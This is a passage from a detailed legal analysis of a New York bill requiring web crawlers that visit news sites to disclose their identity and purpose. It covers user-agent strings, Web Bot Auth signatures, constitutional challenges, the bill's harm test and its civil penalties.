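The list is less alarming because the bill protects only news sources. Price comparison tools mostly visit shops, which the bill doesn't protect. Search crawlers do visit news sites, but the major ones already give their names and would only have to add a statement of purpose. Accessibility tools, which may read a page aloud or simplify its layout, mostly act for a single reader, so they raise the same problem as browsers. Security scanners are a stronger reason for concern. Some check huge numbers of sites for known weaknesses, and their operators have no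 reason to find out first which ones belong to newspapers.

The Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, has also asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill. It agreed that AI companies' anonymous bots strain publishers' servers and said they strain its own too. But it objected that mandatory identification would let websites block archivists, journalists and researchers or retaliate against them. It added that a law limited to news sites would not help Wikipedia, which has the same problem with crawlers.

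Some evidence supports the Archive's fear of being blocked. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, popular sites blocked an invented research bot far more often than they blocked Firefox. Most sites still let the bot in, but the sample wasn't limited to news sites, and news publishers are stricter than most about AI crawlers.

The Archive may also have reason to worry because it can't know every use people will make of a saved article, though it can easily put its name in a user-agent string. If that made its disclosure incomplete, its crawler would be a stealth crawler. A publisher could then claim economic harm because some people read the free copy instead of subscribing.

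The best-known examples of useful anonymous crawling come from a letter that EFF and other civil society groups sent to Hochul, quoted at length by Alajaji and Noble in *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject* (2026). Two of the examples are investigations of Amazon. The news site The Markup wanted to see the search results that ordinary shoppers got, so its crawlers identified themselves as Firefox browsers. The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (2021) reported that Amazon placed its own brands and exclusive products ahead of competitors with better ratings. Whether a product was an Amazon brand or exclusive was enough on its own to predict, in seven out of ten cases, whether it would get the top spot. ProPublica used software that simulated an ordinary Amazon customer and found that Amazon steered shoppers to more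 expensive products.

Neither investigation would fall under New York's bill. Amazon is a shop, so it doesn't meet the first condition for a covered news source. The Markup could repeat its investigation under the bill, including the disguise, and Amazon would have no claim. EFF's third example, in which Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation, also falls outside the bill because Facebook isn't a news outlet. The groups also overstate the bill in their letter. They describe a duty on "all web crawlers", when it applies only to those that access covered news sources, and they accuse the bill of "criminalizing" automated access, although the penalties are civil.

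The Amazon examples support the general point that a crawler required to announce itself can't always see what an ordinary visitor sees, because the site can serve it a different page. The bill would apply to a reporter using a crawler to find out whether a newspaper offers different subscription prices to different readers, or which ads it shows to whom.

EFF briefly mentions an even better example, its own browser add-on Privacy Badger. The add-on blocks trackers, the hidden code that follows people from site to site, and EFF finds these trackers by crawling websites anonymously. A broad crawl will include news sites, many of which rely on trackers to sell ads. If Privacy Badger then blocks those trackers, the publishers may earn less, so EFF couldn't be confident that its crawling was harmless in the bill's sense.

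Opponents also worry that the bill will set a precedent. EFF expects similar bills in other states and possibly in Congress, and one that isn't limited to news sites could well cover the Amazon investigations. The federal bill introduced in July is already broader than New York's.

Supporters answer that companies running honest crawlers have little to lose. When Gianaris introduced the bill, the News/Media Alliance wrote that many legitimate companies, such as Google and OpenAI, already identify their crawlers. Tim Kennedy, whose company publishes The Post-Standard in Syracuse, called the requirement "a basic level of transparency" in Government Technology's *New York May Ban Identity-Concealing Bots From News Sites*. He said a bot would have to disclose "who it works for" and how its operator plans to use the content. The harm requirement also supports their argument, because an anonymous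 crawler that harms nobody would be legal.

This answers most of NetChoice's list well, since a search engine can identify itself and a security scanner that makes a handful of requests is unlikely to do any damage. It works poorly for Privacy Badger or a reporter checking a newspaper's prices, because disclosure could spoil their results and the harm requirement might not protect them if their findings cost the publisher money.

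The bill does not exempt research, journalism or archiving. A broad exemption would have been easy to abuse. If the bill exempted every non-profit, for example, an AI company could get its articles from Common Crawl, a non-profit. An exemption for small crawls would be harder to abuse and would protect most studies and investigations, though not the Internet Archive.

### Outlets and operators outside New York

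Covered outlets don't have to be based in New York, as Martinez and colleagues note, and the bill's definition of "operator" doesn't mention location. The bill would therefore apply to a Texas company that scraped the Los Angeles Times from a data center in Virginia, as long as the newspaper had 1,000 monthly users in New York, which is about one New Yorker in 20,000.

The scraper also has no practical way to avoid New York, because coverage depends on where the newspaper's readers live. It would still come under the bill if it kept its staff, servers and customers out of the state. By contrast, an online shop can refuse to ship to New York, and a website can block visitors from there.

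The bill may reach fewer operators in practice than its text covers. The attorney general would need a court with jurisdiction over the operator, and a judgment against a scraper with no American assets might be hard to enforce. New York courts also presume that the state's laws don't apply to conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended it. The 1,000-user condition suggests that lawmakers meant to protect outlets based elsewhere. It is much less clear that they meant to regulate crawling that takes place entirely in other states, so a court might require a closer connection to New York.

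An out-of-state operator could also challenge the law under the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state power that courts have long inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. The doctrine mainly prevents states from favoring their own businesses over outsiders, but some courts have used it more broadly against state internet laws. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York law against sending minors indecent material online, partly because people in other states couldn't keep their websites out of New York.

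That argument became harder to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers in those states had to change their barns or stop selling there. The pork producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that rule. The producers lost their challenge to the law, which treated California farmers and out-of-state farmers alike.

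New York's bill would also impose the same duties on scrapers in New York and in other states, and it would protect newspapers equally wherever they are based. A challenger would therefore need a different argument, and *Ross* leaves two open.

Unlike California's pork law, the bill regulates business that takes place wholly outside the state. California's law applied only to pork sold in California, so farmers could still sell other pork elsewhere. New York's would apply to the Texas company even if the crawler, the server and the newspaper were all in other states. In *Ross*, the pork case, the Court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which concerned an Illinois law that could block deals between people with no connection to Illinois. The Texas company could argue that its case is closer to *Edgar* than to *Ross*. New York would reply that a newspaper with 1,000 readers in the state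 has a connection to the state, and that harm to the newspaper affects those readers.

The other argument is that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. Courts weigh the two under the *Pike* test, named after a 1970 case. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about when judges should do this, but six of them were willing to keep the test for laws that don't discriminate. Adding a company's name to a request takes almost no work. Listing every possible use of an article takes more, and the burden would grow if other states demanded the same information in different formats. NetChoice, which often sues over state internet laws, has made part of this argument. In its letter, it doesn't mention the Commerce Clause but warns that a "bespoke New York requirement" could undermine the existing national standard.

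A challenge to the whole law on these grounds would probably fail, because many of the law's applications have an obvious connection to New York. The Texas company would have a better chance if it challenged only the law's application to its own crawling of a newspaper with few New York readers. The attorney general could avoid that challenge by bringing the first case over a newspaper in Albany or Syracuse.

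## What a crawler would have to disclose

Large AI companies already come close to meeting the first duty in section 1752 of the bill, to name the crawler and the company behind it. The second duty is to disclose what the articles could be used for. That goes beyond anything these companies publish now, and the bill doesn't explain how to comply.

### The name in the user-agent string

The user-agent string would have to be "valid and accurate" and give the product, version and company. The table compares one crawler from each of four companies with these requirements. OpenAI publishes GPTBot's full string, and Potent Pages' *How Many Googlebot Crawlers Are There?* has a copy of Googlebot's. Anthropic's help page and Cloudflare's list give only the names of the other two crawlers, so their full strings may already contain the missing items.

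| Crawler | Version | Company | What the operator might have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 1.4 | only in a web address | "OpenAI" |
| Googlebot | 2.1 | in the crawler's name and a web address | "Google" |
| ClaudeBot | not listed | not listed | a version and "Anthropic" |
| PerplexityBot | not listed | in the crawler's name | a version |

OpenAI and Google could argue that the web addresses in their crawlers' user-agent strings already identify them, since openai.com leaves little doubt. Adding the company's name would be easier than arguing this in court. Google's image crawler needs the name more, because its string is just "Googlebot-Image/1.0", with no web address.

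PPC Land (2026) suggested that the version requirement goes further than most voluntary conventions. It changes little for well-known crawlers, since OpenAI and Google already send a version number. The number could help a publisher notice that a crawler began behaving differently after an update, but the operator decides when to change the number.

A string that complies could look like this (the crawler and the company are invented):

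```
Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; HudsonBot/2.3; Hudson Search Inc.; +https://hudsonsearch.example/bot)
```

HudsonBot is the product, 2.3 is the version and Hudson Search Inc. is the company. The bill doesn't require the web address at the end, but Hudson could use that page for its purpose disclosure.

The word "accurate" raises a small problem. OAI-SearchBot's string includes the names of Chrome and the Mac operating system. Crawlers that run on a browser engine often send a browser's name so that sites display properly, as Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Read strictly, the bill would forbid a crawler on a Linux server from naming the Mac operating system. A court would more likely ask whether the string hides the crawler. OAI-SearchBot's string doesn't, because the crawler's own name comes at the end.

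A bigger gap is that the string has to name the company behind the software, which may not be the company using it. OpenAI both makes and runs GPTBot, but a scraper for hire might run Chrome without a window, under the default name HeadlessChrome. Google makes Chrome, so a string with "HeadlessChrome", a version number and "Google" would arguably comply, but the publisher wouldn't know who took its articles.

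The attorney general could answer that section 1752 begins with a general duty to disclose the crawler's "identity" and introduces the string with "including by", so the string may not be enough on its own. The attorney general could also argue that the scraper's own code is part of "any software product making the request". Both answers are reasonable, but lawmakers could have avoided the question by requiring the operator's name. A student who writes her own crawler may have no company to name.

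### What the content "could be used for"

Second, the crawler would have to disclose its "specific nature and purpose", including "all uses and purposes" that the news outlet's content "could be used for". It would have to do this "at the time access is requested" and in a format the publisher can access.

Companies already disclose quite a lot about their crawlers, though NetChoice is right that the full duty has "no precedent in existing industry practice". OpenAI gives a purpose for each of its crawlers. It says OAI-AdsBot, which visits pages that advertisers submit to ChatGPT, is used to check that the page is safe and to decide when to show the ad, and it rules out using the data for training. Anthropic describes what each of its three bots is for.

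These statements cover what a company itself does with the pages. The bill's wording is broader, because "could be used for" also includes uses the operator doesn't plan and uses by others.

Suppose Hudson Search uses HudsonBot both to build a search index and to train a language model, and HudsonBot fetches a story from an Albany newspaper. PPC Land reads the clause, surely correctly, as requiring Hudson to disclose both uses. If Hudson disclosed only "search indexing", HudsonBot would be a stealth crawler even though its user-agent string was accurate.

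Hudson's search engine might also show an AI summary of the story, or its engineers might use the story to test a model instead of training it. In 2028 Hudson might sell its archive to a hedge fund, which could train its own model. All of these uses were possible on 5 June, so on a literal reading Hudson had to disclose them all. Hudson could write "any lawful purpose", which would cover every lawful use but is hardly "specific".

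A court could narrow the clause to the uses that the operator makes, plans or allows its customers to make when it fetches the page. The phrase "at the time access is requested" gives this reading some support, because it could describe which uses count instead of when the disclosure is due. That reading is a little awkward grammatically, since the phrase is joined to the words about format.

On the narrower reading, the sale in 2028 wouldn't make the 2026 disclosure false unless Hudson was already planning the sale when it made the disclosure. The bill doesn't require an operator to keep to the uses it disclosed or to tell the publisher about new ones. A company that sells pages to anyone would still struggle to list its customers' uses. It could disclose "resale, including for AI training", which would give the publisher useful information without naming the buyers.

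The right disclosure can also differ from site to site. If OpenAI gave "search" as its purpose, that would be complete at a newspaper that admits its search crawler but bars GPTBot, its training crawler. It would be incomplete at a newspaper that admits both, because OpenAI may use a single fetch for training too. OpenAI's page explains this rule in a sentence, which works for a person but not for a server that has to decide automatically.

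### Where to put the purpose disclosure

All this would not fit in a short string, and Martinez and colleagues warn that providing it that way may be "technically impossible." But the bill requires a user-agent string only for the crawler's identity and leaves the format of the purpose disclosure open, so NetChoice's complaint that the bill would lock operators into a "rigid protocol" also seems wrong. Operators' difficulty would instead be that nobody has told them which format is good enough.

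The easiest option is to link to a web page from the user-agent string, as OpenAI and Google already do. The publisher receives the link with the request and can open it in a browser. But the operator can edit the page at any time, so a publisher may be unable to prove what the page said on the day of a visit. Keeping dated versions of the page would solve this problem.

An operator could instead add another labelled line, called a header, to each request. Meunier and Major mention that a crawler could state its intent this way. HudsonBot's header could be:

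```
Crawler-Purpose: search, ai-training
```

The header's name is invented. Hudson could change the header's content for each site, and the publisher's server could use it to admit or refuse the request. The publisher would have to set up its log to record the header, because common log formats leave out most headers.

The third option is a registry. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a small file, or card, in which an operator describes its crawler. A registry would list these cards or link to them, so that publishers' software could look crawlers up. A shortened card for HudsonBot could look like this:

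```
{
  "client_id": "https://hudsonsearch.example/bot",
  "client_name": "HudsonBot",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "crawler",
    "purpose": "search",
    "rfc9309-compliance": true
  }
}
```

The "trigger" field separates crawlers that run by themselves from tools that fetch a page for a user. The last field is a promise to follow robots.txt. The purpose field is unfinished. The draft's example allows only one purpose, so it omits Hudson's training use, though a note in the draft suggests allowing several. The field also describes the "intended use" of the data, which is narrower than the bill's wording. The proposal lets registries require a login, but a private registry would probably fail the bill's test if the newspaper couldn't access it.

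A header or a registry works only if publishers and operators agree on what its terms mean. The AI Preferences group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has been working on definitions for nearly two years, so that websites can state which uses they allow. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group is close to a definition of AI training and has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. The group is still arguing over a broader category that includes fetching a page to answer a chatbot user's question.

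Companies also interpret the same term differently. The shared robots.txt entry that four AI companies backed in October is meant to let websites refuse AI training. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* limits it to "foundational generative AI training". Rijo (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply it to grounding in Gemini. If each company used its own definition in its disclosures, "AI training" could mean different things for different crawlers.

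The bill doesn't choose a format for the disclosure or tell any state agency to choose one. It is also inconsistent about timing. The opening of section 1752 lets a crawler disclose "at the time or before" it accesses the site, while the purpose clause mentions only the time of the request. A page that is online during the visit and linked from the crawler's user-agent string probably satisfies both. A careful operator would use that page to list its current and planned uses and mention any resale, and would keep old versions of the page. Operators would have 90 days to prepare after the bill became law.

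### Checking a crawler's name

A false user-agent string breaks the duty to be accurate, but it looks just like a valid one because operators write their own strings. PPC Land describes research in which a single question to the chatbot Grok triggered 16 requests from 12 IP addresses, impersonating human browsers. The bill would penalize this impersonation if it harmed a covered news site, but it wouldn't help the site detect it.

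Websites usually check a crawler's name against published IP ranges, but these lists go out of date because cloud companies rent addresses to many customers and reassign them over time. Meunier and Major add that a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, takes specialist knowledge to set up and may come with a bad reputation from earlier use.

Web Bot Auth would let a crawler prove its name with a cryptographic signature. For HudsonBot, it would work like this:

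1. Hudson creates two linked keys, which are essentially very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own website.
2. When HudsonBot wants an article, it uses the private key to sign a short text. The text includes the newspaper's domain name, the address where Hudson publishes its public key, and an expiry time.
3. HudsonBot sends the signature and these details in three headers, along with its ordinary request.
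4. The newspaper's server fetches the public key from Hudson's website and keeps a copy for later visits. A company that filters the newspaper's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can do this for it.
5. The server checks the signature against the public key. The check succeeds only if someone with Hudson's private key signed the text.

The request would look roughly like this (the long values are shortened):

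```
GET /news/budget-vote HTTP/1.1
Host: albanypaper.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; HudsonBot/2.3; Hudson Search Inc.; ...)
Signature-Agent: sig="https://hudsonsearch.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1780668131;expires=1780668191;keyid="q7Xf...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:m4Tz...:
```

The "created" and "expires" values are times in seconds, and this signature lasts one minute. Cloudflare recommends about that long, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, while the IETF draft's recommended maximum is 24 hours. A short life is safer because the basic signature covers the newspaper's domain name but not the particular article, so anyone who copied it could request other pages from the same newspaper until it expired.

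A valid signature links a request to a web address but doesn't show who controls that address. Anyone can register a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and write that the protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". The newspaper would still have to find out whether hudsonsearch.example belongs to Hudson Search Inc. The signature doesn't verify the crawler's purpose either. HudsonBot could state its purpose in a signed header, but the signature would prove only that Hudson made the statement.

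Stealth crawlers can also leave their requests unsigned. The charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* excludes techniques for distinguishing non-participating bots from people. A newspaper can't tell from a missing signature whether a request with a Chrome string came from a crawler or a person. Signatures are more useful against impostors. If Hudson signed every request, a newspaper could refuse any unsigned request that used HudsonBot's name.

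### The standards work and EFF's objection

Web Bot Auth is already in use, though the standard is unfinished. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and began accepting signatures in its verified bots program that July, according to Rijo. The IETF approved a working group in October 2025, but its *WebBotAuth Charter* slides acknowledge that the first meeting revealed no clear view of the work's scope. The group had planned to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026, but it adopted the signature draft only on 1 September and hasn't yet adopted the proposed card for describing crawlers.

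OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs some of its agent's requests but still advises sites to check IP addresses first. In *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, Rijo (2026) reported that Meta began signing a few requests around 12 October without announcing it. So a publisher that blocked every unsigned crawler today would also block many honest ones.

The AI Preferences group has adopted two drafts, one that defines terms such as "AI training" and one that lets sites attach preferences to their pages. Neither includes the shared robots.txt entry for refusing training. That entry comes from an individual submission, which anyone can send to the IETF and which has no official status. Cooper thinks the entry may become the standard in practice anyway, because the largest search and AI companies have promised to support it. She criticizes the lack of a matching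 entry for search, which would have let sites easily allow search while refusing training.

EFF opposes much of this work. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, accepts that bots can strain websites and supports efforts to protect sites from the most aggressive ones. But she objects that cryptographic identification would also help sites block competitors, critics and anyone who hasn't paid. If sites admitted only bots on an approved list, they could charge for a place on it, and researchers, archivists and startups that couldn't pay would lose access. EFF says this would give website operators "veto power" over investigations, archives and accessibility tools.

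The group's own documents contain the proponents' case. Signing is voluntary, and a crawler can start without a site's permission or a central registry. It needs only a web address and a key, which cost far less than a block of IP addresses. Small crawlers could therefore gain the most, since they now have few ways to prove who they are. The charter also commits the group to addressing effects on the openness of the web and avoiding "architectural bottlenecks". An earlier *DRAFT Charter* stated more firmly that the design should not introduce any new "choke points" around the identity of bots.

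This only partly answers EFF. Signing is voluntary, but sites can refuse crawlers that don't sign, and if enough did, signing would become compulsory in practice. EFF's worry about payment is also realistic. Cloudflare began accepting signatures the same day it launched a service for charging crawlers, and Rijo points out that a site has to identify a crawler before it can charge for access.

Many sites already refuse crawlers they can't verify, so signatures could give small operators access to some sites that now turn them away. Signatures wouldn't help a researcher whom a site wants to keep out.

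New York's bill would not require signatures, and it would leave sites free to block whomever they like. But it would put legal pressure on crawlers to identify themselves, which Web Bot Auth leaves voluntary. EFF's objection is therefore stronger against the bill than against the standard.

### Whether New York can require the disclosures

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. An operator could argue that section 1752 would force it to make statements about its business. Its chances would depend largely on whether the court applied the lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).

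In that case, an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require this disclosure. It held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a business's own services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Outside this exception, a law that dictates what someone must say usually faces strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail.

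The Court showed the limits of *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including many that opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. Unlicensed clinics had to disclose that they weren't licensed. The clinics won on both points, five to four. *Zauderer* didn't cover the first notice because it concerned the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court found the second notice unjustified and unduly burdensome even under *Zauderer*. California had shown only a hypothetical problem, and a clinic might have to put a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages on a billboard with a two-word message.

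New York's naming requirement would probably survive if *Zauderer* applied. A crawler's name, version and company are uncontroversial facts about the operator's own product, and disclosing them adds only a few words to a line the crawler already sends. New York could also point to real examples of disguised crawling, though the evidence of how much it harms publishers is thin.

It is less certain that *Zauderer* applies, because a user-agent string isn't an advertisement and the publisher isn't the crawler's customer. The federal appeals court that covers New York has read *Zauderer* fairly broadly. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it let Vermont require labels on lamps that contain mercury, although the state aimed to reduce pollution, not to prevent deception. Those labels were still for buyers, so New York would be asking the court to extend *Zauderer*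 to disclosures for people who aren't customers. The state could also argue that it was regulating access to someone else's server and that the string was only a technical part of that access.

The purpose disclosure is easier to attack. A company's current use of an article is a fact, but a list of everything the article "could be used for" is partly a prediction. The list might also reveal an unannounced product, and having to include every possible use would be an undue burden. If courts read the clause to cover only current and planned uses, it would have a decent chance of surviving under *Zauderer*.

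Operators might cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court in California ruled that X would probably win its challenge to parts of a state social media law. Those parts required companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought this forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. The case helps operators only to a limited extent, because stating that a crawler collects pages for AI training is much closer to a plain fact.

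If a court struck down the purpose disclosure, the naming requirement could survive, because section 1755 directs courts to keep the rest of the law when they find one part invalid. A stealth crawler would then be one that didn't properly identify itself, which is closer to what most people mean by the term.

PPC Land expects that operators could also challenge the "all uses" clause as unconstitutionally vague. Due process requires that a law give people fair notice of what they must do and not leave officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court held that business regulations with civil penalties can be less precise than criminal laws, but that laws which threaten free speech need more clarity. Both points apply here because the bill's penalties are civil and the clause compels speech.

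*Hoffman Estates* also held that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge the law on the ground that it might be vague as applied to others. A company that disguised its crawler as Chrome and disclosed nothing would have no real doubt about what it had done wrong. Hudson would have a better argument if the attorney general sued it for failing to predict the 2028 sale. The attorney general could avoid that dispute by first suing a company that had hidden its name.

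People who run crawlers for noncommercial purposes have the stronger First Amendment claim. *Zauderer* grew out of the weaker protection that courts give advertising. Reporters, academics and archivists who crawl the web aren't advertising anything. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity. The Court treated the appeals as fully protected speech even though the fundraisers were paid, but it indicated that a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals. By analogy, New York might be able to require a researcher's crawler to identify itself but not to list every use of the data.

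Even requiring a name can be unconstitutional in some settings. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A reporter investigating a newspaper's subscription prices could argue that she also needs anonymity, and that the newspaper would learn about her story from a purpose disclosure before she had finished it.

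New York would answer that the leaflets are a poor comparison because a crawler uses the newspaper's server. The First Amendment doesn't generally give reporters a right to use other people's property or exempt them from laws that apply to everyone. But in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., accepted that scraping can have First Amendment protection and let part of a challenge to a federal computer crime law go ahead. The challenge came from researchers who wanted to use fake accounts to test job websites for discrimination.

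The reporter would therefore have a serious case, especially against having to disclose her crawler's purpose, but she could lose. If she won, the court could exempt investigations like hers and still enforce the law against AI companies.

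## When hidden crawling would be illegal, and the penalties

Under section 1753, the violation is deploying a stealth crawler "in a manner that would damage, impair or burden" a covered news source's operation "or otherwise cause a news source economic harm". An operator could ignore every disclosure duty in section 1752 without breaking the law, as long as its crawler did no harm. The official summary in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9934A* (2026) describes only this harmful deployment as prohibited.

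A court would probably require some kind of harm before finding a failure to disclose illegal. The bill lets the attorney general sue only over acts "stated to be unlawful", and section 1753 is the only place where it calls anything a violation. The attorney general could still argue that failing to disclose is illegal by itself, because section 1752 says a crawler "shall" disclose.

The table applies both conditions to four invented crawlers that visit an Albany newspaper.

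| Crawler | Full disclosure | Effect on the newspaper | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student's script that poses as Chrome and fetches ten articles | no | negligible | probably not |
| A scraper that poses as Chrome and slows the site down | no | overloaded server | yes |
| A disguised crawler that supplies a chatbot's news summaries | no | lost readers | arguably |
| HudsonBot, which ignores robots.txt and slows the site down | yes | overloaded server | no |

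HudsonBot wouldn't violate the bill because it isn't a stealth crawler. The bill doesn't mention robots.txt or limit the number of requests, so an operator that discloses everything could fetch pages that robots.txt disallows, and send enough requests to crash the server, without violating the bill. Supporters could fairly reply that the newspaper can block a crawler that identifies itself. The newspaper might also have a claim under older law.

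The bill doesn't require the missing disclosure to have caused the harm. If Hudson left resale out of HudsonBot's purpose disclosure and the crawler then overloaded the server, Hudson would be liable, even though disclosing the resale wouldn't have reduced the load.

### What counts as harm

To find a "burden", a court would probably look for an effect that the publisher could notice, such as slower pages or higher hosting costs. Any request uses a little of a server's capacity, so if that alone were a burden, the harm test would exclude almost nothing. The bill doesn't specify how large the effect has to be.

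A judge might look for guidance in trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California used it to stop an auction comparison site from crawling eBay. Bidder's Edge made about 100,000 requests a day, which eBay estimated was at most about 1.5% of eBay's traffic. The judge was concerned that other companies would copy Bidder's Edge and together slow eBay down. New York's attorney general could make the same argument about a disguised crawler that is only a small part of a newspaper's traffic.

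"Economic harm" could cover much more, because the bill doesn't define it, as NetChoice complained. Tim Kennedy, the Syracuse publisher, named "added defensive technology and lost revenue" as the costs of bots, according to Government Technology. Senator Gianaris accused tech companies of "diverting readers away from the publishers' own websites" in a memo quoted by Bloomberg Government. That is good evidence that he meant lost readers to count as economic harm.

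If they do, a single request could be enough. Suppose a disguised crawler fetches one story from the Albany newspaper and a chatbot summarizes it for 5,000 people. If 500 of them would otherwise have opened the story, and each visit earns two cents from ads, the newspaper loses $10, even though the request itself cost it almost nothing.

An operator would argue that a crawler that identified itself could have supplied the same summary and lost the newspaper just as many readers. That is a good argument if the newspaper admits such crawlers, but it fails if the newspaper had blocked the operator's named crawler and the operator returned disguised as Chrome, because the disguise then made the summary possible. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading blocks this way, and such conduct would probably give the attorney general the strongest kind of case based on lost readers.

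An operator could also ask for a narrower reading of "economic harm". Courts often limit a general phrase at the end of a list to things like the specific ones before it. Here the specific words all concern a site's operation, so the phrase might cover bandwidth bills but not lost readers. But the word "otherwise" suggests that lawmakers wanted to add something, and Gianaris's memo also supports the wider reading.

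### Whether the state has to prove an injury

Section 1754 complicates the harm test. Once a court is satisfied that the defendant has violated the article, "no proof shall be required that any person has been injured thereby." NetChoice takes this to mean that economic harm needs no proof of actual injury, but the clause can be read in at least three ways.

The clause applies only after the court has found a violation, and a violation already requires a harmful manner of deployment. The broadest reading of the clause would instead cancel the harm test, so the state would only have to show that a crawler didn't make the disclosures. That would make half of section 1753 pointless, which courts try to avoid.

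The word "would" in section 1753 more naturally means that the state would have to prove that the crawling was of a kind that would cause harm, but not that it did. An expert could testify, for example, that 200 requests a second would slow down a site of that size, even if nobody had measured the slowdown. This reading fits the attorney general's power to sue an operator who is only "about to" break the law.

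The clause may also be standard language about remedies. Many sections of New York's General Business Law let a court issue an injunction without proof that anyone was injured. The wording causes trouble in this act because harm is part of the offense, while most of those sections ban some conduct outright. The New York State Senate's April version, which relied on lawsuits by publishers, had no such clause. Lawmakers added it when they gave enforcement to the attorney general, which suggests that they borrowed it from other laws the attorney general enforces.

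The second and third readings are compatible, and together they seem the most likely result. The state would have to show that this kind of crawling was harmful, but would not have to calculate anyone's losses. That would still help the attorney general considerably, because publishers have produced little evidence of what hidden crawlers cost them.

### What the attorney general could do

Only the attorney general could bring a case under the bill, because lawmakers deleted the publishers' right to sue. A newspaper could complain to the attorney general's office but couldn't make it act.

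The attorney general could ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the crawling. Because a case can take years, the bill also allows preliminary relief under article 63 of the state's civil procedure rules. A judge could order the operator to stop while the case is pending, or issue a temporary restraining order sooner. An operator who disobeyed could be held in contempt. An early order might hurt a company whose product depends on fresh news more than the fine would.

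The civil penalty is up to $15,000 "per day for each violation". If a crawler harmed one site every day for 30 days, the maximum would be $450,000. With more sites, the maximum depends on what counts as a violation. Martinez and colleagues point out that each crawl could be a violation, or the count could depend on the number of days of crawling. The table assumes that a disguised crawler harms ten sites for 30 days and makes 1,000 requests a day to each.

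| What counts as one violation | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole operation | 30 days × $15,000 | $450,000 |
| The crawling of each site | 10 sites × 30 days × $15,000 | $4.5 million |
| Each request | 300,000 requests × $15,000 | $4.5 billion |

The text gives some support to the first two. Section 1753 makes it illegal to "deploy" a stealth crawler, so an operator could argue that it deployed one crawler once. The attorney general could respond that the same sentence refers to harming "a" covered news source, in the singular, so each source is a separate violation. The attorney general's reading seems better, because the harm test depends on what happened to a particular source. Counting each request as a violation would fit poorly with a penalty that runs by the day, and the resulting fine, billions of dollars for a month of crawling, might violate the constitutional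 ban on excessive fines.

Counting by site would matter most for publishers that own many sites. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, has more than 45 publications and brands. If 45 of them qualified as covered news sources, 30 days of harmful crawling on all 45 could cost an operator $20.25 million.

These are all maximums, and the bill doesn't tell judges how to choose a lower figure. The penalties would go to the state, not to the newspapers. Publishers might still recover money if the attorney general also used Executive Law section 63(12), which allows restitution and damages when a business repeatedly breaks the law.

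Operators abroad would be harder to punish. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) in a New York scraping case named Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company, among the defendants. American courts can have jurisdiction over foreign companies that do business in the country. A California court accepted a case against Bright Data, an Israeli scraping company, because the company had enough contacts with the state. Collecting penalties would be harder, since courts generally refuse to enforce those owed to another country's government. Foreign courts would have been more likely to enforce damages awarded to a publisher, so moving enforcement to the attorney general may have weakened the bill against foreign scrapers.

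### Claims that publishers already have

Publishers can already sue scrapers under several older laws, but each leaves a gap where hidden crawling is concerned.

Trespass to chattels most closely matches the part of the harm test that concerns servers, and it applies whether or not a crawler identifies itself. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers New York upheld an injunction against Verio, which used software to collect the contact details of people who had just registered domain names. As in the eBay case, the court considered that others might copy Verio.

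In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court set a stricter standard, requiring actual impairment of the property or a substantial loss of its use. Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California applied that standard in May 2024 in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, a case about whether Bright Data could scrape public posts from the social network X. X said the scraping reduced its capacity for legitimate users but gave no details, and Alsup dismissed the claim. He noted that a scraper may burden a server less than a browser does, because it may need one file where a browser loads dozens.

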